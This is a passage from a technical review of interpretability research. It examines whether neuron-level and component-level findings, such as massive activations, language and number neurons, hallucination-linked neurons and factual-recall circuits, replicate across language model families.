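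A neuron usually means a coordinate of the MLP block's hidden layer, but most of the critical units are in the output of the block's final matrix, so they appear to be coordinates of what the block adds to the residual stream. The paper's count of over 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B also suggests that it defines neurons differently, since the model's hidden layers contain only about 2.4 million. Zeroing 1,000 of the most sensitive hidden-layer units in the smaller models raised perplexity to between 43 and 498, which is serious damage but much less than zeroing a few critical units causes.

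### Massive activations

The critical units may be a sign of massive activations, a few enormous values in the residual stream that researchers had already found in many models. Sun and colleagues, who described them in 2024, define a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size. Massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates and on a few tokens, often the first one in the text. They are not MLP neurons, but MLP blocks seem to create them. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they first appear in the output of an MLP block in Llama, GPT-2 and Qwen models.

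Later work found the same pattern in newer families. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found massive activations in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, and they grew with model size in each family. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B they emerge at one layer and then keep nearly the same direction through the following layers, whatever the input.

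Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single coordinate of the input to one MLP block. The block produces them when this coordinate is large enough or, in some models, small enough. The researchers confirmed this in six models from four families. Their explanation is that under this condition the block's output grows roughly with the square of its input, as expected of gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the same input. An ungated neuron's output grows only in proportion to its input, so GPT-2 and OPT, which have ungated neurons, would need a different explanation.

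Massive activations appear in many model families, but models differ greatly in how much they depend on them. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set these activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, and separately set them to their average value. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
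|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing massive activations with their average does no harm, so they act as constants that carry almost no information about the text. Setting them to zero severely damages some models but not others, even within the Gemma 2 family. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would be damaged. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI.

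The critical units that Qin and colleagues found may well produce massive activations. Both involve a few fixed coordinates of MLP output, and Gemma-7B is by far the worst affected model in both studies. Qin and colleagues argue that their units are not outliers of scale, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors but not massive activations, which are large at any precision. Halving the critical units' values in Llama-3.3-70B raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, while cutting them to 30% raised it to about 2,200, as we would expect if the model needs a value to be large but not exact.

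A simple test would be to fix the critical units at their average values. If the model kept working, those units would be acting as constants too. Another test would be to run Qin and colleagues' search on OPT-6.7B, since zeroing massive activations has no effect in that model.

### Dead and positional neurons

A result can depend partly on the activation function, as an earlier finding about OPT shows. In 2023 Voita and colleagues examined OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters and found many dead neurons, meaning neurons that never activated on a large and varied collection of text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were dead.

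In OPT, which uses ReLU, a neuron that "never activates" outputs exactly zero on every token. ReLU is also flat below zero, so if a neuron's input is negative on every token, its weights get no gradient during training and the neuron can stay dead. GELU and Swish give small non-zero outputs for most negative inputs. For GPT-2 or Llama, researchers would therefore have to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as inactive, and the number of dead neurons would depend on that threshold.

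The more general finding, that many neurons are off most of the time, replicates better. The inputs to GPT-2's universal neurons are usually well below zero, which would make their activations exactly zero under ReLU. The sharp boundary between dead and living neurons does not replicate.

Voita and colleagues also found positional neurons in OPT, whose activation depends mainly on how far into the text a token is. In the smaller models, some of them marked particular ranges of positions, while the larger models represented position less explicitly. Gurnee and colleagues found position neurons in GPT-2, which uses GELU, so OPT's use of ReLU can't be the cause. But both models add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the first MLP block receives the position directly. Pythia and Llama instead build position into the attention calculation. If positional neurons depend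 on the added vectors, they should be rarer or weaker in these families. Pythia would be a particularly good test because it uses GELU, like GPT-2.

### Do shared components explain the recurrence?

Entropy neurons may recur because models share softmax and normalisation. Training could independently produce the same way of lowering confidence in every model that has both.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed normalisation from GPT-2 to test its role. Working one normalisation layer at a time, they replaced the divisor, which normally varies from token to token, with a fixed number and trained the model briefly after each change. GPT-2 medium's prediction error rose only slightly. They then ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in both versions of GPT-2 medium, which increased the error in the original model but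 had no effect in the model without normalisation.

The result was almost inevitable, because a last-layer neuron that writes only into the null space can affect the output only through normalisation. Still, it usefully confirms that the neurons' small direct effects don't matter. The ablations also had less effect in a control model that got the same extra training but kept its normalisation, so part of the decline came from the training. The model without normalisation was overconfident, as we would expect if its entropy neurons had stopped working, though Baroni and colleagues think there were other causes too.

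Normalisation therefore seems necessary for entropy neurons, but it doesn't determine how strong they are. All the models that Stolfo and colleagues tested have normalisation, yet the share of the neurons' effect that it mediates varies widely. Models also have other ways to adjust confidence, including token frequency neurons, so they need not all rely on the null space to the same extent.

Massive activations in GPT-2 and Llama models also depend on normalisation, but the concentration of attention associated with them mostly doesn't. In many models, attention heads place much of their attention on the first token, and researchers had proposed that massive activations cause this through normalisation. Removing normalisation from GPT-2 medium eliminated the first token's unusually large residual vector, but the share of heads that gave that token at least 30% of their attention fell only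 from 55% to 45%. Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with normalisation replaced by a function that limits each value separately. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, yet attention remained concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly.

None of these experiments changed softmax, so the only evidence for its role is mathematical. Training two otherwise identical models, one with softmax and one with a different output function, would show whether entropy neurons still form without it.

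## Do neurons for particular languages, grammar and numbers reappear?

Shared components such as normalisation may explain why entropy neurons recur, but nothing in the architecture requires a neuron that responds to Chinese or to plural subjects. If such neurons recur across model families, it is probably because the models were trained on similar text.

### How researchers select language neurons

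Most studies of language neurons use a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Researchers run text in several languages through a model. For each neuron, they calculate p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero. They divide each p_k by the sum over all the languages to get q_k. The score is

LAPE = −Σ_k q_k log q_k

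This score is low if the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages, and highest if it is equally active in all of them. A neuron that is almost never active can also score low, so researchers first discard neurons whose p_k is below a threshold in every language. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a threshold of about 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B at the usual setting. Researchers then keep the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores. The table shows four made-up neurons.

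| Neuron | French | Italian | Chinese | LAPE | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 | French neuron |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.81 | French and Italian, if the cut-off allows |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 | Rejected, active in every language |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.28 | Rejected, too rarely active |

In gated models, Kargaran and colleagues count a neuron as active if its gate is above zero. The score therefore leaves out the other factor in the activation, which determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector.

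LAPE labels a fixed percentage of any model's neurons as language neurons, so finding them in a new model doesn't show that the result has replicated. The usual test is to set one language's neurons to zero and measure how much perplexity rises on text in each language. If the neurons are specific to that language, perplexity should rise most on its text. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reran LAPE on Gemma 3 12B and found this pattern.

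### Where the neurons are

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and the 8B and 32B versions of the multilingual Aya-Expanse, using text in 21 languages. The number of language-specific neurons varied widely by language. Llama had 1,492 for Tibetan, 681 for Chinese, 269 for French and only 61 for English. In all four models, languages with non-Latin scripts tended to have more neurons, and related languages shared many. In Llama, Swedish and Danish shared 290, well over half of each language's neurons.

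The most consistent finding about language neurons is probably that related languages share some of them. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) also found this overlap across models with 12 languages. The overlap isn't very surprising, since Swedish and Danish, for example, share many words and would often produce the same tokens.

The finding about which layers contain these neurons did not replicate. In Llama-3.1, most were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, and in the other three models they were also mainly in later layers. Earlier studies of models such as Llama 2 had found one group in the early layers and another in the late ones, although in BLOOM, an older multilingual model, they were also mainly in the late layers. Gurgurov and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture or training data explain the discrepancy.

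The choice of text may matter just as much. Kargaran and colleagues applied LAPE to the same Llama 3.1 8B, but with 11 programming languages and English. Most of the neurons it selected were in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. The model's design and training can't explain the difference, though the selection settings might, since they changed too.

### Changing the output language

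Gurgurov and colleagues also tested whether the neurons control which language a model writes in. They asked six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in each language. They set the neurons for the question's language to zero and raised those for a different target language by their average activation in that language. With the largest sets of neurons, Llama-3.1 answered in the target language 55% of the time. Changing the neurons this way worked better for languages that are common in training data. When they switched off the neurons for English, Llama sometimes answered English questions in Spanish, French or Russian, and Mistral-Nemo fell back on similar languages in a slightly different order.

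Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, studied 18 languages in two sizes each of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3, a family for Southeast Asian languages that has Qwen2.5's architecture. They fixed each language neuron at the highest average activation it had reached on any sentence in its language. In the smaller model of each family, this made the correct answer to a factual question more likely in the target language, relative to the same answer in the original language, in about 92% of cases.

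This measure is generous because it counts any shift, however small. Oddly, when the questions were in Indonesian, fixing Gemma 2 2B's English neurons at zero shifted the answers towards English every time by this measure, just as amplifying them did. Neurons that are off in these models usually have slightly negative activations, so fixing the English neurons at zero probably raised their activations a little.

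The translation results are more informative, and suggest that the French neurons affect which language the model writes in much more than how well it translates. When the prompt asked for a translation from English without naming the target language, amplifying these neurons raised the score for French in all six models, by 4 to 25 BLEU points. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale. When the prompt named French, amplifying them changed the score by between −4.2 and +0.2 points.

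Effects on other tasks were small and varied between models. Amplifying a language's neurons changed accuracy in that language by an average of −0.8 to +1.3 points, depending on the model and test. On one reasoning test, Chinese accuracy improved in Qwen2.5-0.5B but not in Qwen2.5-7B. The steering effect therefore replicated in three families, but any benefit to reasoning or knowledge did not.

*Language Unalignability* (2026) reports a similar limit in nine models from five series. It used LAPE neurons to try to improve translation involving Yami, an Austronesian language. Neurons for Filipino or English did worse than control neurons for an unrelated language. The neurons LAPE finds may mark which language is present without being the ones that help the model translate it. The experiments neither confirmed nor ruled out this explanation.

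### Programming languages without neurons of their own

LAPE worked less well on programming languages. Kargaran and colleagues chose the same number of neurons for each language in Llama 3.1 8B and in CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama 2 further trained mostly on code. In Llama 3.1, ablating a language's neurons usually raised perplexity most on that language, but ablating the C# or Java neurons did not raise it much more on that language than on others. In CodeLlama, only the English neurons were clearly specific to their language. Ablating more than 12,500 neurons sometimes damaged other languages more than the intended one.

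C# and Java resemble several other programming languages, so a model may handle them with shared neurons. Kargaran and colleagues think CodeLlama's training led it to share neurons among programming languages generally, but they tested only two models, both from the Llama family. The finding that models have language-specific neurons did not replicate for some languages, even though LAPE returned a full list of candidate neurons each time.

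### Selecting neurons by their contribution

A neuron can be active mainly in Vietnamese text without helping the model process Vietnamese. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) therefore select neurons by their estimated contribution to the output. They divide the model's output score among the units that produced it, working backwards layer by layer and keeping the total constant. This gives each neuron a relevance score for each text. They choose neurons whose relevance has high kurtosis (a few extreme values) in one language but low kurtosis in the others, then test the choice by ablation.

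Researchers selected neurons for English, Chinese and Vietnamese in Llama-2-7B and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice test in each language. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English, by CRANE | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese, by CRANE | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese, by CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
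| Chinese, by LAPE | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| Vietnamese, by LAPE | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Random, same number as Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Ablating the Vietnamese neurons reduced Vietnamese accuracy to the level of guessing, but it also lowered English accuracy by more than 10 points. The English neurons were even less specific, since ablating them lowered accuracy by 11 points in English and 9 in Vietnamese. The paper concludes that CRANE outperforms both LAPE and random selection in every setting, but its figures for Chinese contradict this. Ablating CRANE's Chinese neurons lowered Chinese accuracy by 1.6 points, while ablating random neurons lowered it by about 3.

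The LAPE neurons had less effect than random ones on the multiple-choice test, which may be because the model doesn't need to write in the language to answer. Le and Li also asked open questions, which do require writing, and ablating LAPE's Chinese or Vietnamese neurons still did not lower the scores for answers in those languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that neurons selected only by LAPE in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B had weaker effects on their own language, and more diffuse effects on others, than neurons selected only by a newer method.

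Le and Li then ablated the same neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat, without selecting them again. Ablating the Vietnamese set lowered Vietnamese accuracy from 40.7% to 28.7% and English accuracy by only 2.9 points, so the effect was more specific in the chat model than in the base model. Ablating the English set lowered Vietnamese accuracy more (7.0 points) than English accuracy (3.1), and ablating the Chinese set barely affected Chinese accuracy. Only the Vietnamese result clearly carried over, and because the chat model started from the base model's weights, this does not show whether the result would hold in independently trained models.

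### Seventeen models and two rankings

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ran the broadest test of these claims in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*. They searched 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to a language or to the size of a number. They also studied two findings about the residual stream.

The language test used 44 matched sentences in Chinese and English. The researchers ranked neurons on 32 of them, set the top-ranked neurons for one language to zero, and measured prediction error on the other 12. Selectivity is the rise in error in the intended language minus the rise in the other. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, setting the Chinese neurons to zero raised the error by 10.7 nats per token on a Chinese sentence (a nat is a unit of prediction error), but by only 0.5 on an English one.

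The table groups the results by family. The last two columns concern number neurons.

| Family | Models | Chinese selectivity | English selectivity | English significant | Bell-shaped share of top 30 number neurons | Digit–word correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 7 | 1.0 to 3.3 | −0.5 to 3.7 | 3 of 7 | 0–10% | 0.01 to 0.64 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 6.0 to 9.8 | −4.2 to −0.7 | 0 of 4 | 17–43% | 0.64 to 0.69 |
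| Phi | 2 | 4.6 to 9.1 | −0.7 to 0.2 | 0 of 2 | 13–27% | 0.59 to 0.68 |
| Mistral | 2 | 6.8 to 7.5 | −1.0 to 1.1 | 1 of 2 | 17–40% | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 1 of 2 | 0–23% | 0.51 to 0.69 |

The Chinese neurons were significantly selective in all 17 models, but the English neurons in only five. This difference depends on how Wu and colleagues ranked the neurons, so it may not mean that models keep Chinese in separate neurons and spread English more widely. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the error, which estimates how much the error would change if the neuron were set to zero. When they instead ranked neurons in nine of the models by how much more active each neuron was in one language, the Chinese and English neurons were each significantly selective in seven.

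Two made-up neurons show how this can happen. Neuron P has an average activation of 5 in English and 1 in Chinese, with a gradient of 0.01 in both. Neuron Q has activations of 0.5 and 0.4, with a gradient of 1. P ranks first among English neurons by difference in activation (4 against 0.1), but Q ranks first by difference in estimated effect, which is activation times gradient (0.1 against 0.04). Ablating Q would do much more damage, but almost equally in both languages (0.5 and 0.4), so Q would look unselective. Ablating P would do little damage, but mostly in English (0.05 and 0.01). If many of the influential neurons for English are like Q, English would fail under the gradient ranking and pass under the activation ranking.

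Wu and colleagues also added the two selectivities and found a positive total in all 17 models. They take this to mean that ablation hurts the intended language more in every model, but a large positive selectivity for Chinese can outweigh a negative one for English. In Llama-3.1-70B the total is 8.8 − 4.2 = 4.6, although ablating its English neurons hurt Chinese more than English.

The table also suggests that neurons for a model's main language may be harder to isolate. The Chinese effect is weakest in the Qwen models, which were trained heavily on Chinese, and Chinese failed under the activation ranking only in two Qwen models. LAPE found very few English neurons in Llama-3.1. In CodeLlama, which was trained mostly on code, English was the only language with clearly specific neurons. A model may use much of its general machinery for the language it processes most often. Nobody has tested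 this directly, but one could do so by training the same small model on different mixtures of two languages.

### Neurons for the size of a number

Wu and colleagues gave each model prompts of the form "The number is 17", with numbers from 1 to 40. In every model, the best neuron's activation tracked the number, with a correlation of 0.68 to 0.98 on numbers they had not used to select it.

A correlation near 0.98 is hard to explain unless the neuron's activation closely tracks the size of the number. The lower correlations are weaker evidence, because a neuron that only distinguished two-digit numbers from one-digit ones would have a correlation of about 0.72 over this range.

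The shape of the response also depended on the selection method. Selecting neurons by correlation returned only monotonic neurons, whose activation keeps rising or falling as the number grows. A neuron that peaks in the middle of the range and falls off equally on both sides has a correlation of zero, so this method can't find it. Wu and colleagues then selected neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted their responses, and they found bell-shaped neurons, which respond most to numbers of a particular size, in all 17 models. These neurons were common among the 30 best-fitting neurons in Llama, Phi and Mistral but rare in Qwen.

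The researchers compared responses to numbers written as digits and as words, such as "17" and "seventeen", to test whether the bell-shaped neurons respond to quantity or only to particular digits. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B peaked near 18 in both formats, and its two response curves had a correlation of 0.96. The average correlation for bell-shaped neurons was 0.59 to 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. It was usually lower in Qwen. Neurons tuned to number appear in all five families, but the families differ in how common each shape is and how far the response extends beyond digits. The test doesn't show whether models use these neurons to compare numbers.

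The other two findings concern directions in the residual stream. A simple linear model could predict the latitude and longitude of cities from the residual stream in all 17 models. Adding a direction for a concept such as Paris made related words more likely at every model size. When the individual neurons most selective for a concept were held at a high activation, the text got worse and the concept did not appear. Those neurons' selectivity also fell by more than half on new sentences.

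### Grammatical agreement

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) looked for grammar units in seven models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-3B, Falcon3-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3 4B, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B. The units are coordinates of the residual stream. These coordinates don't correspond between models, so the study can show only whether the models share a pattern of organisation.

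The test sentences covered 67 grammatical phenomena in English, with 1,000 pairs for each. The two sentences in a pair differed slightly, and only one was grammatical. For each phenomenon, the researchers selected the 1% of units whose activation size at the end of the sentence differed most reliably between the two versions. When they selected units separately from each half of the sentences, the two sets overlapped by 63–95%, compared with 1% by chance.

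Units for different kinds of agreement overlapped. Agreement between determiner and noun ("these dogs"), between subject and verb ("the dogs bark"), and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the word it refers to shared on average 15–23% of their units with each other, but only 6–8% with phenomena unrelated to agreement. As a further control, the researchers swapped nouns or verbs in ways that changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. Units sensitive to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, close to the lower end of the range for agreement, so some of the shared units may respond to word changes generally.

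Zeroing a phenomenon's units reduced accuracy on held-out sentence pairs by 7.6 percentage points on average, while zeroing random units reduced it by 1.7. The size of the effect did not replicate well across models. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, by about 4 to 5.5 in four other models, and by only 0.8 in DeepSeek.

Massive activations might explain some of this variation, since setting them to zero did the most damage in Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The agreement study also fixed units at their average values, which should leave massive activations nearly intact, and this still did more damage than fixing random units. Comparing the two kinds of ablation in each model would show how much of the large effect in Gemma and Mistral remains when units are fixed at their averages.

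The comparison of languages used only Gemma. Agreement units for English overlapped by 10% on average with those for Russian and by 2% with those for Chinese. The researchers also compared units for subject–verb number agreement across 57 languages, or 1,586 pairs. Languages with more similar syntax shared more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Across 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian to none for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. The LAPE studies also found overlap between related languages, though similar languages often share vocabulary and script as well as syntax.

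### Neurons linked to hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons that predict hallucination, meaning plausible but false answers. They tested two sizes each of Mistral, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, from 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that it answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They measured each neuron's share of its MLP block's output while the model answered. They then trained a classifier with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero, and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

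Fewer than one neuron in a thousand remained. On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for classifiers trained on equally many random neurons. They also beat the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions in all six models. Their one failure was on questions about invented things, where Llama-3.1-8B's classifier scored 43%, worse than guessing.

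Amplifying the H-Neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when challenged, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance broadly. The effect was smaller on average in the three larger models, and it did not always grow steadily with amplification.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a related medical model. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so chance is 0.5. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 for trivia, 0.97 for biomedical questions and 0.63 for web questions. Detection therefore replicated, but the number of neurons did not, since the search returned 4 to 9 neurons in Gemma and the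 original figures imply about 35 in the same model.

The causal effect was also small. Setting the hallucination neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so a less compliant model could score lower even if it made fewer false claims.

The individual neurons were not stable either. Across the three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons that the search selected in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When two neurons carry almost the same information, the penalty tends to keep only one, and small changes in the data can determine which. Three neurons appeared at the same positions in both Gemma and MedGemma, which suggests that the models share an origin.

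It is also unclear how widely one set of H-Neurons applies. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six subject areas. Classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on the subject they were trained on but only 0.56 on other subjects. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer in Gemma, where a classifier trained on trivia reached 0.87 on biomedical questions, but one trained on biomedical questions reached only 0.63 on trivia.

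Gao and colleagues showed that the same search succeeds in three model families, but they trained a separate classifier for each model and did not compare the neurons they found. Comparing them is difficult when each model writes its own answers, because different models get different questions wrong. Researchers could instead run the same set of true and false answers through a Llama model and a Gemma model and check whether the H-Neurons in both are active on the same false answers.

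## Do different models recall facts and compare numbers with the same components?

Single neurons often have no close match in another model, but larger components may still have the same function in different models. Researchers have compared whole MLP blocks and attention heads across models, often on the simple tasks of recalling a fact and deciding which of two numbers is larger.

The best-known claim about how models recall facts comes from studies of GPT-style models by Meng and colleagues in 2022 and Geva and colleagues in 2023. They concluded that early MLP blocks retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token, such as "Tower" in the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and that attention heads later move the answer to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "Paris". Researchers can test this claim on a model of any size because it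 is about a type of component and its rough location, not a specific neuron.

### How causal tracing works

Meng and colleagues located the early MLPs by causal tracing, a kind of activation patching that compares three runs of a model. The clean run uses the ordinary prompt. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer. The third run is also corrupted, but the researchers restore one component's output at one token to its value from the clean run. The component's indirect effect is

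IE = P_restored(answer) − P_corrupted(answer)

For example, suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, and restoring the early MLP outputs at "Tower" to their clean values raises it to 0.45. The indirect effect is 0.35, half of what the noise removed. A single layer's MLP usually has too little effect to measure, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, which means causal tracing finds a range of layers rather than an exact one.

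### Early MLPs or early attention?

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested the claim on 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, EleutherAI's GPT-J, three Llama 3 models, five Qwen2.5 models and four DeepSeek models. They used 100 facts that the models recalled correctly, and intervened in three ways.

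The first, restoring, works as in causal tracing. The second, severing, starts from a restored state but holds either the MLP or the attention outputs at their corrupted values. If severing cuts the indirect effect from 0.35 to 0.07, an 80% drop, the recovery depended heavily on the severed component. The third, knocking out, uses the ordinary prompt and sets the MLP or attention outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. Choe and colleagues then counted how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

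In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs generally had the largest effect. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. Knocking out early MLPs did substantial damage in most GPT models, as did knocking out early attention in most Qwen models. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models rely more on early attention than on MLPs to recall facts.

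The same pattern is reported in Qwen and DeepSeek models, but these aren't independent families, because the DeepSeek models are distilled versions of Qwen and Llama models. Each mostly behaves like the model it came from. Eight of the 17 models therefore descend from Qwen weights.

The pattern also varies within families. Knocking out early MLPs did the most damage in Llama 3.1 8B, while knocking out early attention did the most in Llama 3.2 3B. However, restoring showed no clear role for early attention in the 3B model, so the two methods gave conflicting results. Early attention contributed to recall in GPT-2 Large, unlike in the other GPT-2 models.

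Choe and colleagues looked for an explanation and didn't find one. Early attention still had a large effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B when every subject was a single token, which suggests that the effect doesn't just come from attention gathering the pieces of a long name, such as "Angela" and "Merkel", before the MLPs recognise it. The width of the MLP blocks, the number and type of attention heads, and the vocabulary size did not separate the two groups of models. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has a vocabulary almost as large as Qwen's but recalls facts more like GPT-2. Choe and colleagues did not test differences in training text.

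### Why restoring and severing disagree

Severing leads to a different conclusion than restoring. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where restoring had the most concentrated effect and measured how much the indirect effect fell.

| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

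By this measure, all four models depend mainly on MLPs, and GPT-2 XL depends on attention more than Qwen does. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a severed attention layer, so they trust the knockouts more. They may be right, but the knockouts measure how many related words the model produces, not whether it answers correctly.

Restoring a component tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back, while severing it tests whether the recovery depends on it. If a model has two routes to the same fact, restoring either one will help bring the answer back, but severing only one will have little effect.

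Models seem to have more than one way to recall a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to find the smallest set of layers that had to process a fact's subject for the model to answer correctly. This processing ended early in both models, on average at layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. For about four-fifths of the facts in each model, they also found a second set of layers that worked. These alternative sets included later layers, and it isn't clear whether a model uses them when nobody intervenes.

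Some model families may have more redundant neurons than others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found groups of neurons involved in answering questions that chain two facts together. In each of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, patching these groups changed the answer to six of seven questions, and patching random neurons changed none. For one question in Qwen, four in Llama and five in Gemma, the group contained subsets with no neurons in common that could each change the answer. Seven questions are too few to establish a difference between families, but the results show how a search that finds one working set of neurons can miss another.

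Choe and colleagues' results also have a simpler explanation. Early attention in Qwen may prepare the subject's representation, which the MLPs then use to retrieve the fact. If so, restoring attention would help recall and knocking it out would hurt recall. Severing attention would do little if the restored state already contained what attention had added, but severing the MLPs would still block retrieval. Qwen's MLPs would then have much the same role as GPT-2's. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

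A newer study fits this explanation better than it fits a fundamental difference between the families. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran causal tracing on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. In all four, the main early site was the MLPs at the last subject token. Early attention also contributed, but less, in Qwen and in Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights. Both studies therefore found that early attention contributes in Qwen, but only Choe and colleagues found that it contributes most. Park and Jo used over 500 facts per model, many more than Choe and colleagues.

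The other diffusion model, LLaDA, is a more demanding test because its developers trained it from scratch. It had the same early site, but restoring activations there recovered only 17–31% of the lost probability, depending on the model's confidence, compared with 65–86% in Llama. Facts seem to pass through the same region in LLaDA, but recall is spread more widely across the model.

These differences matter for editing facts. Choe and colleagues suggest targeting attention more than MLPs when editing Qwen models. But when Park and Jo edited early-to-mid MLPs in Dream, the model produced the new answer for at least 93% of the edited facts. They also note that the best place to edit a fact need not be where causal tracing locates it, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored there.

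### One recall process from GPT-2 to Llama 2

In an earlier study, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found much more agreement between models. However, they examined a later stage of recall, at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. They tested OPT-1.3B, Llama-2-7B and three sizes of GPT-2, mainly on 15 countries and their capitals.

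One proposed process for recalling facts has three steps. Given "The capital of France is", attention heads in the middle and later layers copy "France" to the last token. The next MLP block strengthens the output of the useful heads and weakens that of others. A later MLP block then pushes the residual stream away from "France" and towards "Paris".

To test the last step, Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP block's output as a weighted sum of the attention heads' outputs and the incoming residual stream, plus a constant vector. They compared this constant vector with the direction from the country's unembedding vector to the capital's. The table shows the cosine between the two, where 1 means they point the same way.

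| Model | Layers | Layer where the push occurs | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 10 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 15 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 27 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 19 and 22 | 0.88 and 0.77 |
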